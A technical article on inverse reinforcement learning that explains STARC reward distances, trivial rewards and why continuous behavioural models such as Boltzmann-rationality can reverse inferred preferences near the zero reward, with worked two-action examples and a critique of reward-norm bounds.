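# Normalising and bounding reward functions when inferring them from behaviour

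## Inferring a reward function from behaviour, and when two reward functions count as the same

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Revealed preference is a closely related idea in economics. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention uses in the study of animal behaviour and in engineering, where it is often easier to demonstrate a task than to write down its goal.

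People who only want to copy the demonstrator can tolerate a wrong reward function so long as the copy behaves well, but those who want to know the demonstrator's actual preferences need the reward function itself to be right. A demonstrator that is almost indifferent acts almost at random, so a tiny error in the record of its behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. A natural precaution is to rule out reward functions that make the demonstrator almost indifferent, by normalising all rewards or giving them a minimum size. Whether this works depends on how size is defined, which in turn depends on when two reward functions count as the same.

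### States, policies and returns

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, with a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the transition function τ gives the probability of each next state s′. The reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to that transition. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead carries the weight γᵗ, where the discount γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The expected return of a policy is then

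J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

averaged over the paths that π and τ produce from a random starting state. An optimal policy is one with the highest J. More generally J puts all policies in order from worst to best, and this ordering is what "the agent's preferences" will mean from here on.

We can write J as a dot product, which makes almost everything below easier. The occupancy measure of a policy π, written η(π), is a vector with one entry per transition. Each entry is the sum, over steps t = 0, 1, 2, and so on, of γᵗ times the probability that π makes that transition at step t. If we also treat R as a vector with one entry per transition, then J(π) = η(π) · R. The policy and the environment determine η(π), which does not depend on R, so J is linear in R.

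### From reward to behaviour and back

Inferring R from a policy requires an assumption, called the behavioural model, about how the agent chooses a policy given R. Three behavioural models are standard, and all use some version of Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

Under the optimality model, the agent takes only actions with the highest Q*. (If several actions tie, the convention is that the agent picks among them with equal probability, so that each reward function yields exactly one policy.) The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes:

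π(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q*(s, a′)).

Better actions are exponentially more likely. The agent approaches optimality as the inverse temperature β grows, and its choices become random as β approaches zero. Under the third model, maximal causal entropy, the agent maximises expected discounted reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for the entropy (randomness) of its own choices at each step. The resulting policy has the same exponential form, with 1/α in place of β and a "soft" version of Q* that accounts for the agent's future randomness. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several connections that the traveller might miss. An optimal traveller may take the faster route, but one who makes mistakes has reason to prefer the direct train, and the entropy model roughly captures this preference.

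*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states the inverse problem in a form that does not depend on any particular algorithm. Let f be the behavioural model, a function from reward functions to policies. An observer sees a policy π and searches a candidate set R̂ for a reward function R with f(R) = π. The observer assumes that R̂ contains the true reward function. R̂ may contain every reward function, or fewer if the observer knows something in advance, for example that the reward depends only on the state.

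If the behaviour came from some other process g, the model is misspecified. Models of human behaviour are always misspecified to some degree, since nobody believes that people are exactly Boltzmann-rational. The set-up is also idealised, because the observer gets the whole policy, as if from unlimited data. It is strict in that any R in R̂ that fits is a legitimate answer, so a guarantee of accuracy has to hold for all of them.

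### Changes that leave the ordering of policies intact

Multiple reward functions R always fit the same behaviour. Much of this ambiguity is harmless, because a reward function can change a great deal without changing how it orders policies. Three kinds of change preserve this ordering.

Potential shaping starts from an arbitrary function Φ on states and sets

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

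The agent loses Φ(s) on leaving a state and gains γΦ(s′) for the state it enters. In the discounted sum along any path, each gain cancels the loss at the next step, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. No policy affects the starting state, so J shifts by the same amount for every policy. Adding a constant k to every transition is a special case, with Φ equal to −k/(1 − γ) everywhere.

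Redistribution over next states (S′-redistribution in the papers) changes the rewards for individual outcomes of an action but keeps the action's expected immediate reward the same. Suppose an action leads to one state with probability 0.8 and to another with probability 0.2. Adding 1 to the reward for the first outcome and subtracting 4 from the reward for the second leaves the expected reward unchanged. Transitions that cannot happen may receive any reward.

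Positive scaling multiplies R by a positive constant. J scales with it and the order of policies stays as it was.

These changes clearly preserve the ordering of policies. It is harder to show that no other changes do, which Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two reward functions therefore order all policies alike if and only if some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. The geometry in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes this result plausible. The vectors η(π) of all policies form a polytope, a solid body with flat faces, inside a flat subspace. Each reward function acts as a linear function on that body. Two linear functions that rank all the points of a solid body in the same order can differ there only by a positive factor and a constant.

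Behaviour carries a little more information about R than the ordering of policies does. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a Boltzmann-rational or maximal causal entropy policy determines R up to shaping and redistribution. The policy also determines the scale of R, because an agent with reward 2R acts less randomly than one with reward R. If either model is correct, every reward function that fits the policy gives the true ordering of policies, so the ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the observer watched the agent.

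The optimality model does worse, because reward functions with the same optimal policies can order the other policies differently. For example, an agent that always picks the first of three actions could have rewards (2, 1, 0) or (2, 0, 1), which rank the other two actions in opposite orders. Such pairs of reward functions exist in every case except a single state with two actions.

### Trivial reward functions

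A reward function is trivial if every policy has the same expected return under it. The simplest example is the zero reward R₀. An agent with a trivial reward is indifferent between all policies.

Trivial rewards form a linear subspace of the space of all reward functions. Suppose R and R′ are trivial, with J equal to j for every policy under R and to j′ under R′. Because J is linear in the reward, any combination xR + yR′ gives every policy the return xj + yj′, which does not depend on the policy. The subspace contains every constant reward k, which gives every policy the return k/(1 − γ), and many other rewards. A trivial reward orders policies exactly as the zero reward R₀ does, so by the theorem above it comes from R₀ by shaping, redistribution and scaling. Scaling leaves R₀ unchanged, so the trivial rewards are exactly those that shaping and redistribution can produce from R₀.

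This subspace is large. With n states and m actions, a reward function has n²m entries. Skalse and Abate calculate that shaping and redistribution account for nm(n − 1) + n dimensions, which leaves n(m − 1). For 10 states and 4 actions, 370 of the 400 dimensions are trivial rewards and only 30 have anything to do with preferences. The length of R as a vector depends on all 400.

### A distance between reward functions

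Judging whether an inferred reward function is nearly right requires a distance between reward functions. Euclidean distance is the obvious choice, but a poor one, because it doesn't reflect how reward functions order policies. For any non-trivial R, the Euclidean distance between R and 100R is 99 times the length of R, although both order policies identically. The distance between 0.01R and −0.01R is only 0.02 times the length of R, although their orderings are opposite, so the best policy under one is the worst under the other. The first pair is therefore 4,950 times as far apart as the second. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan used Euclidean distance in an earlier study of misspecified human models, and Skalse and Abate object to it for this reason.

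Their replacement is a STARC distance (the name stands for "standardised reward comparison"). The computation has three steps.

1. *Project.* Every reward function splits in exactly one way into a trivial part and a part at right angles to all trivial rewards. Keep the second part and call it c(R), the canonical part of R. By Pythagoras' theorem c(R) is also the shortest reward function that shaping and redistribution can make out of R.
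2. *Scale to length one.* Divide c(R) by its length ‖c(R)‖ to get s(R). If R is trivial, c(R) is zero and stays zero.
3. *Take half the Euclidean distance.* Set d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖.

(Choosing the shortest reward within a class of equivalents, as the first step does, has nothing to do with imposing a minimum norm, which is a lower limit on the size of every candidate.)

Projection removes the effects of shaping and redistribution, and dividing by the length removes those of scaling. All non-trivial rewards then lie on a sphere of radius one, with the trivial rewards at its centre. Two points on the sphere at angle θ have distance sin(θ/2). The distance is 0 exactly when two rewards order all policies alike, and 1 when their canonical parts point in opposite directions, meaning the orderings are opposite. Skalse and Abate also give a value of about 0.5 for canonical parts at right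 angles. This looks like a mistake, because their own formula gives sin 45°, or about 0.71, for a right angle, and 0.5 for an angle of 60°. No theorem depends on this value, but it does affect how serious readers should consider an error of 0.5.

Every non-trivial reward is also at distance exactly 0.5 from R₀, because the sphere has radius 1 and the formula halves it. This holds however small the reward is, so 0.000001R is as far from R₀ as R is. Leaving trivial rewards at the centre is a convention, but the alternatives are limited. The opposite preferences R and −R are at distance 1 from each other, so by the triangle inequality their distances to R₀ must add up to at least 1. If R₀, which represents indifference, is equally far from both, as symmetry suggests, that distance must be at least 0.5.

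### What the distance guarantees

The case for this distance rests on regret, the return that somebody loses by trusting the wrong reward function. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the inferred one. Suppose a planner moves from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because π₂ is at least as good under R₂. The true loss is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). On its own this number says little, since it grows with the scale of R₁, so the right comparison is with the whole range of returns on offer, max J₁ − min J₁. Skalse and colleagues proved two bounds. There is a constant U, the same for all pairs of reward functions in a given environment, such that for every such move

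J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

There is also a positive constant L such that for every pair of reward functions some such move loses at least

L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The upper bound means that a small distance guarantees low regret, however the planner uses R₂. The lower bound means that if the distance is large, there is a pair of policies for which R₂ is a bad guide. Both bounds concern the worst case, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of regret is strong. A planner who considers only sensible policies may lose far less.

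The three-step recipe also works with other norms and other linear ways of removing the trivial part, including normalisation against a reference policy. Skalse and colleagues showed that if two distances each have both an upper and a lower regret bound, each is at most a constant multiple of the other. Choosing among these variants therefore changes the constants in a result but not whether small errors stay small.

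They also tested how well such distances track regret, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and measuring regret only between optimal policies. A STARC distance that uses a fixed policy's values to remove the trivial part had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for the older EPIC distance. In large environments one has to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates can be poor. In a simulated robot arm, a shaped copy of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.90 from it, on a scale from 0 to 2, when the correct distance was 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, with 1.26 for a reward for a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward.

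EPIC, proposed earlier by Gleave and colleagues, was the most widely used reward distance when Skalse and Abate wrote. It ignores differences due to potential shaping and scale, but not those due to redistribution over next states. Skalse and Abate point out that redistribution alone can turn any R into two reward functions whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1. All three standard behavioural models give identical policies for such a pair. Each model would therefore fail under EPIC even with perfect data and no misspecification, so EPIC is unsuitable for studying what misspecification adds.

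EPIC gives an upper bound on regret, but the bound is relative to the length of R₁ rather than the range of J₁, and the length can be huge when the range is tiny. EPIC has the advantage of not depending on τ, which helps when the environment is unknown or about to change, whereas a STARC distance is always relative to a particular τ and γ.

### The smallest example: two actions

With one state and two actions, everything above reduces to arithmetic. Both actions lead back to that state, so a reward function is a pair of numbers (r₁, r₂) and a policy is a number p, the probability of the first action. The results in this subsection follow from the definitions.

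The expected return is J(p) = (r₂ + p(r₁ − r₂)) / (1 − γ). It rises with p if r₁ > r₂, falls if r₁ < r₂, and is flat if the two are equal. So the trivial rewards are the pairs (k, k), and here they are all constants. Redistribution has nothing to work with, since there is only one next state, and shaping adds the same number to both rewards. Projecting out the direction (1, 1) gives

c(R) = ( (r₁ − r₂)/2, (r₂ − r₁)/2 ), with length |r₁ − r₂| / √2.

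The canonical part depends only on the difference r₁ − r₂. Scaling it to length one leaves only the sign of that difference, so the distance between two reward functions is 0 if they have the same sign or are both trivial, 1 if they have opposite signs, and 0.5 if exactly one of them is trivial.

As for behaviour, the future is the same after either action, so the two values of Q* differ by exactly r₁ − r₂. The Boltzmann-rational policy is

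p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))),

and maximal causal entropy gives the same formula with β = 1/α. Running it backwards gives r₁ − r₂ = (1/β) ln(p/(1 − p)). With β = 1, an agent that takes the first action 88.1% of the time has a difference of about 2. Its behaviour reveals nothing about r₁ and r₂ separately. If the observer has β wrong, the inferred difference has the wrong size but still the right sign.

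The regret bounds hold here with U = 2 and L = 1. If the signs are opposite, the distance is 1 and a planner can lose the entire range of J₁. If the inferred reward is trivial, the distance is only 0.5, but the planner can still lose the entire range because it is indifferent and might do anything, so U must be at least 2.

The table compares R = (3, 1) with several other reward functions, using β = 1.

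| Reward (r₁, r₂) | r₁ − r₂ | c(R) | Probability of first action | Euclidean distance from (3, 1) | STARC distance from (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = (3, 1) | 2 | (1, −1) | 0.881 | 0 | 0 |
| 100R = (300, 100) | 200 | (100, −100) | almost exactly 1 | 313 | 0 |
| (103, 101) | 2 | (1, −1) | 0.881 | 141 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| 0.01R = (0.03, 0.01) | 0.02 | (0.01, −0.01) | 0.505 | 3.13 | 0 |
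| −0.01R = (−0.03, −0.01) | −0.02 | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.495 | 3.19 | 1 |

The reward closest to R in this table by Euclidean distance is the indifferent reward (2, 2). The reward (103, 101) produces exactly the same behaviour as R but is a hundred times as far away. The last two rows have opposite preferences and are as far apart as the STARC distance allows, but their behaviour differs by only one percentage point.

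## Why small errors near the zero reward can reverse the inferred preferences

An observer has to estimate a demonstrator's policy from a limited number of choices, and the assumed behavioural model is at best roughly right about how the demonstrator makes them. Either problem can give the observer a slightly different policy from the one that the model assigns to the true reward function. Skalse and Abate formally defined the requirement that a small error in the policy should lead to only a small error in the inferred reward function, and proved that the standard continuous models don't satisfy it.

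### What counts as a small error

Let f be the behavioural model that the observer assumes, and g the process that really turns the demonstrator's reward function into behaviour. To compare policies we need a distance D between them, for instance the Euclidean distance between their lists of action probabilities. The process g is a δ-perturbation of f if it differs from f, but never by much:

D(f(R), g(R)) ≤ δ for every R in the candidate set R̂.

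Robustness has a longer definition. With d as the STARC distance, f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold for all reward functions in R̂:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
3. Every policy that g produces is also a policy that f can produce.
4. f and g are not identical.

The first condition matters most. If the true reward R₂ leads to the policy g(R₂), and the observer infers R₁ because f(R₁) matches that policy, then R₁ must be within ε of R₂. The second condition requires the same accuracy when the model is correct. Without it, a model could pass only because g happens to avoid the policies that f cannot interpret accurately. The third ensures that the observer never sees a policy that is impossible under the model. The fourth, that f and g differ, is a matter of wording, since a correct model isn't misspecified.

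Finally, f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if it is ε-robust to misspecification with every δ-perturbation g that satisfies the third condition. This is a worst-case standard, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to fail it. No two reward functions are more than 1 apart, so the guarantee is informative only when ε is below 1.

Checking every possible g would be hopeless, but there is a simpler property that involves f alone. The model f is ε/δ-separating if

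d(R₁, R₂) > ε implies D(f(R₁), f(R₂)) > δ.

In words, reward functions that are far apart must produce policies that are far apart. This resembles continuity from policies back to reward functions, which is the direction in which the observer has to reason. It differs from continuity of f, which requires nearby reward functions to produce nearby policies.

### Why robustness and separation are equivalent

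Suppose first that f is ε/δ-separating, and let g be a δ-perturbation that satisfies the third condition. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then f(R₁) is within δ of f(R₂), because g(R₂) is. Because f is separating, reward functions more than ε apart have policies more than δ apart, so R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart, as the first condition requires. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the policies are at distance 0, and the same reasoning gives the second condition. The fourth condition holds because a perturbation differs from f by definition.

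Now suppose that f is not ε/δ-separating. Then there are two reward functions R₁ and R₂ that are more than ε apart but whose policies are within δ of each other. Let g swap these two policies and agree with f everywhere else:

g(R₁) = f(R₂), g(R₂) = f(R₁), and g(R) = f(R) for all other R.

For each reward, the policies given by f and g are at most δ apart, and g produces the same set of policies as f. But when the true reward is R₁, the observer sees f(R₂) and may infer R₂, which is more than ε away from R₁. So f is not ε-robust to δ-perturbation.

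The swap does nothing if f(R₁) and f(R₂) are the same policy, a case that the proof by Skalse and Abate does not cover. The second condition then fails whatever g is, so f is not robust to any perturbation that exists. However, a model with no δ-perturbations satisfies the definition trivially. The optimality model, for example, has only finitely many policies, so for small enough δ no two of them are within δ of each other and there is nothing to swap. A continuous model on the set of all reward functions always has δ-perturbations, unless it gives every reward function the same policy, because its policies change continuously with the reward and so some distinct policies are arbitrarily close together.

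### Why continuous models fail

Given the equivalence, one pair of reward functions is enough to prove the result. For any non-trivial reward R and any positive number λ, the rewards λR and −λR rank all policies in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1 however small λ is. As λ shrinks, both rewards approach the zero reward R₀. If f is continuous, the policies f(λR) and f(−λR) then both approach f(R₀), so they are less than δ apart when λ is small enough.

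No continuous behavioural model is ε/δ-separating on the set of all reward functions, for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. Therefore, no continuous model that responds to reward at all is robust to perturbation. This holds however small the perturbation is, and however large an error short of complete reversal the observer will accept. The result covers Boltzmann-rationality and maximal causal entropy, since both are continuous.

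The choice of distances matters little. The argument works for every D, including all norms, under which policies with nearly equal probabilities count as close. Skalse and Abate add that a similar result holds for every reward distance with upper and lower regret bounds, if 1 is replaced by the smallest distance between two opposite reward functions.

Skalse and Abate proved that a continuous behavioural model cannot avoid this problem by making behaviour independent of the size of the reward. If f(λR) = f(R) for every positive λ, then letting λ go to zero gives f(R) = f(R₀). As this holds for every R, the agent behaves the same way for every reward, and nothing about its preferences can be learned from its behaviour. So in any continuous model that does allow us to learn something, behaviour must fade towards indifference in at least some directions as the reward shrinks.

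The optimality model ignores the size of the reward, but it is not continuous. With one state and two actions, it has just three policies: always the first action, always the second, or an even split. These are far enough apart for the model to be separating. However, it cannot explain an agent that takes the first action with any other frequency, such as 88.1% of the time. In every larger environment, it also has the ambiguity described earlier.

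### How much error a given reward function can absorb

Robustness declines gradually before it fails at R₀. Skalse and Abate show that a Boltzmann-rational or maximal causal entropy model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if and only if g differs from f and the demonstrator acts as f predicts for a slightly distorted reward function. Formally, g(R) = f(t(R)) for some transformation t that moves every reward function by at most ε in STARC distance.

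Suppose that g has this form and f(R₁) = g(R₂) = f(t(R₂)). Under either model, reward functions with the same policy have the same ordering, so R₁ is at distance 0 from t(R₂), which is within ε of R₂. Conversely, if f is ε-robust to misspecification with g, then for each R, f assigns the policy g(R) to some reward function, which we can call t(R). By the first condition of robustness, t(R) is within ε of R.

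How large a change in R, measured as a vector, does this allow? Since the STARC distance at angle θ is sin(θ/2), a distance of at most ε means an angle of at most 2 arcsin ε between the canonical parts. The rewards within that angle of c(R) form a cone, and the shortest way out of a cone from its axis is at right angles to its side. That path has length

‖c(R)‖ · sin(2 arcsin ε) = 2ε√(1 − ε²) · ‖c(R)‖,

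which is about 2ε‖c(R)‖ when ε is small. Projecting out the trivial part can only shorten a change, so any change in R up to this length is safe for ε below 0.5. Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling come free on top.

Skalse and Abate originally gave the factor as sin(2 arcsin(ε/2)), which is about ε, or half the correct value. They took the distance between the two rewards of length one to be ε, but the STARC distance is half that distance, so they should have used 2ε. For ε = 0.1, the correct factor is 0.199, compared with 0.0999 in the first version. The condition is still sufficient with the smaller factor, but it excludes some tolerable changes. Their longer paper uses the correct factor.

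Whichever constant one uses, the allowance is proportional to the size of c(R), so it is zero at a trivial reward. For example, with one state, three actions and ε = 0.1, the reward R = (2, 1, 0) has canonical part (1, 0, −1), of length 1.41, and the allowance covers any change up to length 0.28. For the reward 0.01R, it covers changes only up to 0.0028. With β = 1, an agent with reward 0.01R is nearly indifferent between the actions, and a small change in the canonical part of its reward changes the list of choice probabilities by about a third as much. A policy error of length 0.0009, less than a tenth of a percentage point, can therefore correspond to a reward change as large as the allowance.

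### Two actions and 38,000 choices

With one state and two actions, the observer infers the right preference, the wrong one or none, so it is easy to calculate how much data the observer needs. Let β = 1 and let the true reward be (0.01, −0.01). The agent then takes the first action with probability 0.505. Under the opposite reward, (−0.01, 0.01), the probability would be 0.495.

Suppose the observer wants a 95% confidence interval of ±0.005, just narrow enough to separate 0.505 from an even split. For n independent choices the half-width is about 1.96 · √(0.25/n), so

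n = 1.96² · 0.25 / 0.005² ≈ 38,400.

With only 1,000 choices, the agent will take its less valued action more than half the time in about 36% of samples. In those samples, an observer who assumes that the agent prefers the action it takes more often would infer the wrong preference. The required number of choices grows with the inverse square of the difference in reward, so a difference ten times smaller requires about 3.8 million choices.

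Collecting more data reduces sampling error but not errors in the model. Suppose the two actions are buttons and the agent has a slight habit of pressing the one on the right, which is the second action. If this habit lowers the frequency of the first action from 50.5% to 49.5%, the observed behaviour is exactly what the model predicts for the opposite preference. This is the swap from the proof, and it could easily occur in practice. A million observations would make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. For an agent with reward (1, −1) and the same β, a habit of this size would lower the frequency from 88.1% to about 87.1%, and the sign of the inferred preference would not change.

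### What if the agent hardly cares?

Skalse and Abate grant that the counterexample is not too worrying by itself. Few agents may have reward functions so close to zero, and learning algorithms may rarely propose them, so it seems natural to leave them out of R̂. More basically, an agent with rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 loses almost nothing if it gets the wrong action, so inferring its preference backwards seems to matter little.

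How serious a reversed preference is depends on whether we measure absolute regret, the true loss J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), or relative regret, which is that loss divided by the range of returns. In the example, with γ = 0.9, returns range from −0.1 to 0.1. If a planner has the sign backwards and moves the agent from its best policy to its worst, the absolute regret is 0.2 and the relative regret is 1. The STARC distance bounds relative regret, so it treats this as the worst possible error.

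For absolute regret the objection is correct, and one can prove it in general. (The derivation uses only the definitions.) Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the inferred one, and suppose that π₂ is at least as good as π₁ under R₂. Then J₂(π₁) − J₂(π₂) is at most zero, so subtracting it from the true loss cannot make the loss smaller:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ (η(π₁) − η(π₂)) · (R₁ − R₂) ≤ (√2 / (1 − γ)) · ‖c(R₁) − c(R₂)‖.

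The second step holds because trivial parts give every policy the same return and so cancel. What remains is at most the product of two lengths, one of which is the distance between two occupancy measures. This distance is at most √2/(1 − γ), because each measure's entries are non-negative and add up to 1/(1 − γ). When R₁ = λR and R₂ = −λR, the right-hand side goes to zero as λ does. So a reversal near R₀ loses little return as measured by R₁.

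Behaviour doesn't reveal those units. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the inverse temperature β and the reward enter the policy only as a product, because Q* scales with the reward. An agent with reward 100R and inverse temperature β/100 therefore behaves exactly like one with reward R and inverse temperature β. Pitis (2026) makes the same point about the entropy-regularised version of the model in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, and concludes that asking for the right temperature is meaningless until the scale of the reward is fixed. Likewise, under maximal causal entropy, behaviour depends only on the ratio of the reward to the entropy weight α.

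An agent that chooses close to 50:50 may therefore be almost indifferent, or it may care a great deal but choose badly, for example because it is distracted or has trouble telling the two actions apart. The table shows three agents that act identically, with γ = 0.9. The last column gives each agent's return when a planner infers the opposite preference and always takes the second action.

| True reward (r₁, r₂) | β | Probability of first action | Return from the agent's own behaviour | Best possible return | Return with the sign reversed |
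|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, −0.01) | 1 | 0.505 | 0.001 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| (1, −1) | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.1 | 10 | −10 |
| (100, −100) | 0.0001 | 0.505 | 10 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

An observer who assumes β = 1 would put all three agents in the first row. Getting β wrong does not by itself change the inferred ordering, but here it makes the stakes look negligible when they may be large. A reversal is easy whenever the product of β and reward is small, as it is for any sufficiently erratic agent. This weakens the argument that such cases are rare, even though near-zero reward functions may well be uncommon.

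A planner that maximises the inferred reward makes the error more harmful, because the reward's scale doesn't affect which policy is best. Always taking the second action is the best policy for both (−0.01, 0.01) and (−100, 100). The agent's noise spread its choices almost evenly, but the planner removes that noise and takes the wrong action every time. In the second row, this lowers the return from 0.1 to −10.

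A more cautious planner could treat the size of the inferred reward as meaningful and act almost at random when it is small. With a Boltzmann-rational policy (β = 1) and an inferred reward of (−0.01, 0.01), it would take the first action 49.5% of the time, and the agent in the second row would get −0.1 instead of −10. But when the inferred sign is right, this planner gets only 0.1 out of a possible 10.

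So absolute regret is the right measure for someone who knows β from another source and weighs the inferred reward against other things in the same units. If they are adding up several people's rewards, for example, a tiny reward with the wrong sign barely changes the total. Relative regret is safer for someone who has only the demonstrations and intends to optimise the inferred reward.

### Guarantees on the absolute error

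Much of the theory of inverse reinforcement learning measures errors in absolute terms, and there the outlook is far better. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, measures how well an algorithm recovers the reward by a weighted error in the reward function's parameters. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) contains a bound of the most reassuring kind:

reward error ≤ policy error / μ.

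Here the reward error is the length of the difference between two reward functions, and the policy error is a distance between occupancy measures. The number μ measures how sharply a penalty on the reward function curves upwards. *Beyond Imitation* concludes that learning a reward is at least as stable as learning the policy.

Such bounds do not contradict the negative result, because they do not directly limit the difference in direction. Suppose ‖c(R₁) − c(R₂)‖ is at most e. If e is smaller than ‖c(R₁)‖, the STARC distance is also bounded, by roughly e / (2‖c(R₁)‖) when e is much smaller. If e is larger than ‖c(R₁)‖, the two reward functions may have opposite orderings. For the reward (0.01, −0.01), whose canonical part has length 0.014, a guarantee of e = 0.02 allows a complete reversal.

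The proof of the bound in *Beyond Imitation* places the target reward where the penalty is smallest. With the simplest penalty, μ/2 times the squared length of the reward, that point is the zero reward, R₀. When the policy error is small, the inferred reward is then certain to be close to R₀, where its direction is least reliable.

Other absolute guarantees have the further limitation that they do not ensure an algorithm finds a single reward function close to the true one. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) discusses algorithms by Metelli, Lazzati, Zhao and their colleagues, whose guarantees limit the largest error in the return of any policy or can be converted into this form. These algorithms can find a close match for each possible true reward, but only if someone specifies the value and advantage functions that distinguish it from the others. (The advantage function compares each action with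 the best one available.) According to *Reward Compatibility*, this is as if the observer already knew which compatible reward function was the true one.

Which agents' rewards are hard to infer depends on how error is measured. Absolute error is a problem for agents that almost never choose the worse action, and relative error for agents that are almost indifferent. In the two-action case with β = 1, the inferred difference in reward is ln(p/(1 − p)). If the observer records p as 0.496 instead of 0.505, the inferred difference changes from 0.020 to −0.016. The absolute error is only 0.036, but the inferred preference is reversed. If the observer records 0.999 instead of 0.990, an error of the same size in the policy, the inferred difference rises from 4.6 to 6.9. The absolute error is more than sixty times as large, but the inferred preference is still correct.

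Some errors are harmless near R₀ even in relative terms, because they shrink along with the reward. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study people who compare sequences of events that they can only partly observe. A matrix B describes what a person believes happened, given what they saw, and a vector G lists the true return of each sequence. The person's choices depend on β times differences between entries of B · G. Lang and colleagues assume that an observer who knew B exactly could infer G from these choices, up to an additive constant. They prove that if the observer's version of B is wrong by at most a small ρ, the error in the inferred return function is at most ρ · ‖G‖ times a factor that depends only on B and on the possible sequences.

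This bound scales with G. If all returns become a hundred times smaller, so does the permitted error, and a small G does not by itself cause a reversal. This is because the error is in a matrix that multiplies G, while the choice probabilities are exact. An error of one percentage point in those probabilities would not shrink with G, and the problem at zero would return. The bound also depends on the length of the whole vector G, including any constant that all sequences share. If every sequence is worth about 1,000 and they differ by 0.02, an error that is tiny compared with ‖G‖ can still exceed the differences that matter.

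## Why fixing or bounding the size of the raw reward does not help

Researchers wanted to exclude the zero reward from inverse reinforcement learning long before anyone studied small errors in the policy, but for a different reason. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally and looked for reward functions that make the observed policy optimal. Every policy is optimal under the zero reward R₀, and under every other trivial reward, so these rewards fit any behaviour without explaining it.

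This reason does not apply under the Boltzmann-rational model, where R₀ predicts that the agent takes all actions equally often. The data can easily refute that prediction. Rewards near R₀ are still dangerous, because a small error in the policy can reverse the inferred preferences. The older methods already limited the size of the reward, though, so the effect of those limits is worth examining.

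### How earlier methods dealt with zero

Ng and Russell turned the problem into a linear program, which Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate. The reward r depends only on the state. In each state, the margin is the amount by which the observed action beats the next best one, measured by the expected value of the state it leads to. The program looks for the r that maximises

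(sum of the margins over all states) − λ · (sum of |r(s)| over all states),

subject to two constraints. The observed action must be at least as good as every other action in every state, and every r(s) must lie between −r_max and r_max.

The program needs the bound r_max because doubling r doubles the whole objective, so without a bound any r that scores better than r = 0 could be scaled up forever. With the bound, the best such r grows until it reaches r_max. The size of the answer is therefore arbitrary, since Zhu and colleagues let users choose any positive r_max. The penalty λ pushes r towards zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that above a critical λ the program returns r = 0, and they recommend a value just below it, which gives the simplest non-zero answer. They also warn that the program will probably return r = 0 if the demonstrator switched between conflicting goals.

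So r_max and λ both limit the reward from above, and only the margins push it away from zero. This can work well when the demonstrator really is optimal. In a 16 × 16 gridworld with λ = 2 and r_max = 100, the recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, and the two optimal policies agreed in 94% of states. (Cosine similarity ignores scale but not constants. Adding the same large number to every entry of both reward functions would push it towards 1 without changing how either one orders policies.)

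Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also used upper bounds. Their reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), and they assume that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. Their algorithm looks for a policy π whose expected discounted feature totals μ(π) are close to the expert's, μ_E. The bound on w turns closeness in features into closeness in return:

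|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

This guarantee is absolute, so it requires an upper bound on the size of w but no lower bound. Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm need not recover the true reward function.

One step of their algorithm amounts to scale normalisation. It picks the w of length at most 1 under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin. Lengthening w increases any positive margin, so the chosen w has length exactly 1 whenever some w makes the expert beat all those policies. In a simpler variant, w is the difference between μ_E and the algorithm's current approximation to it, and its length is at most ε when the algorithm stops. If the error in the estimate of μ_E is longer than that difference, w can point in the wrong direction, and rescaling it to length 1 afterwards would not correct its direction.

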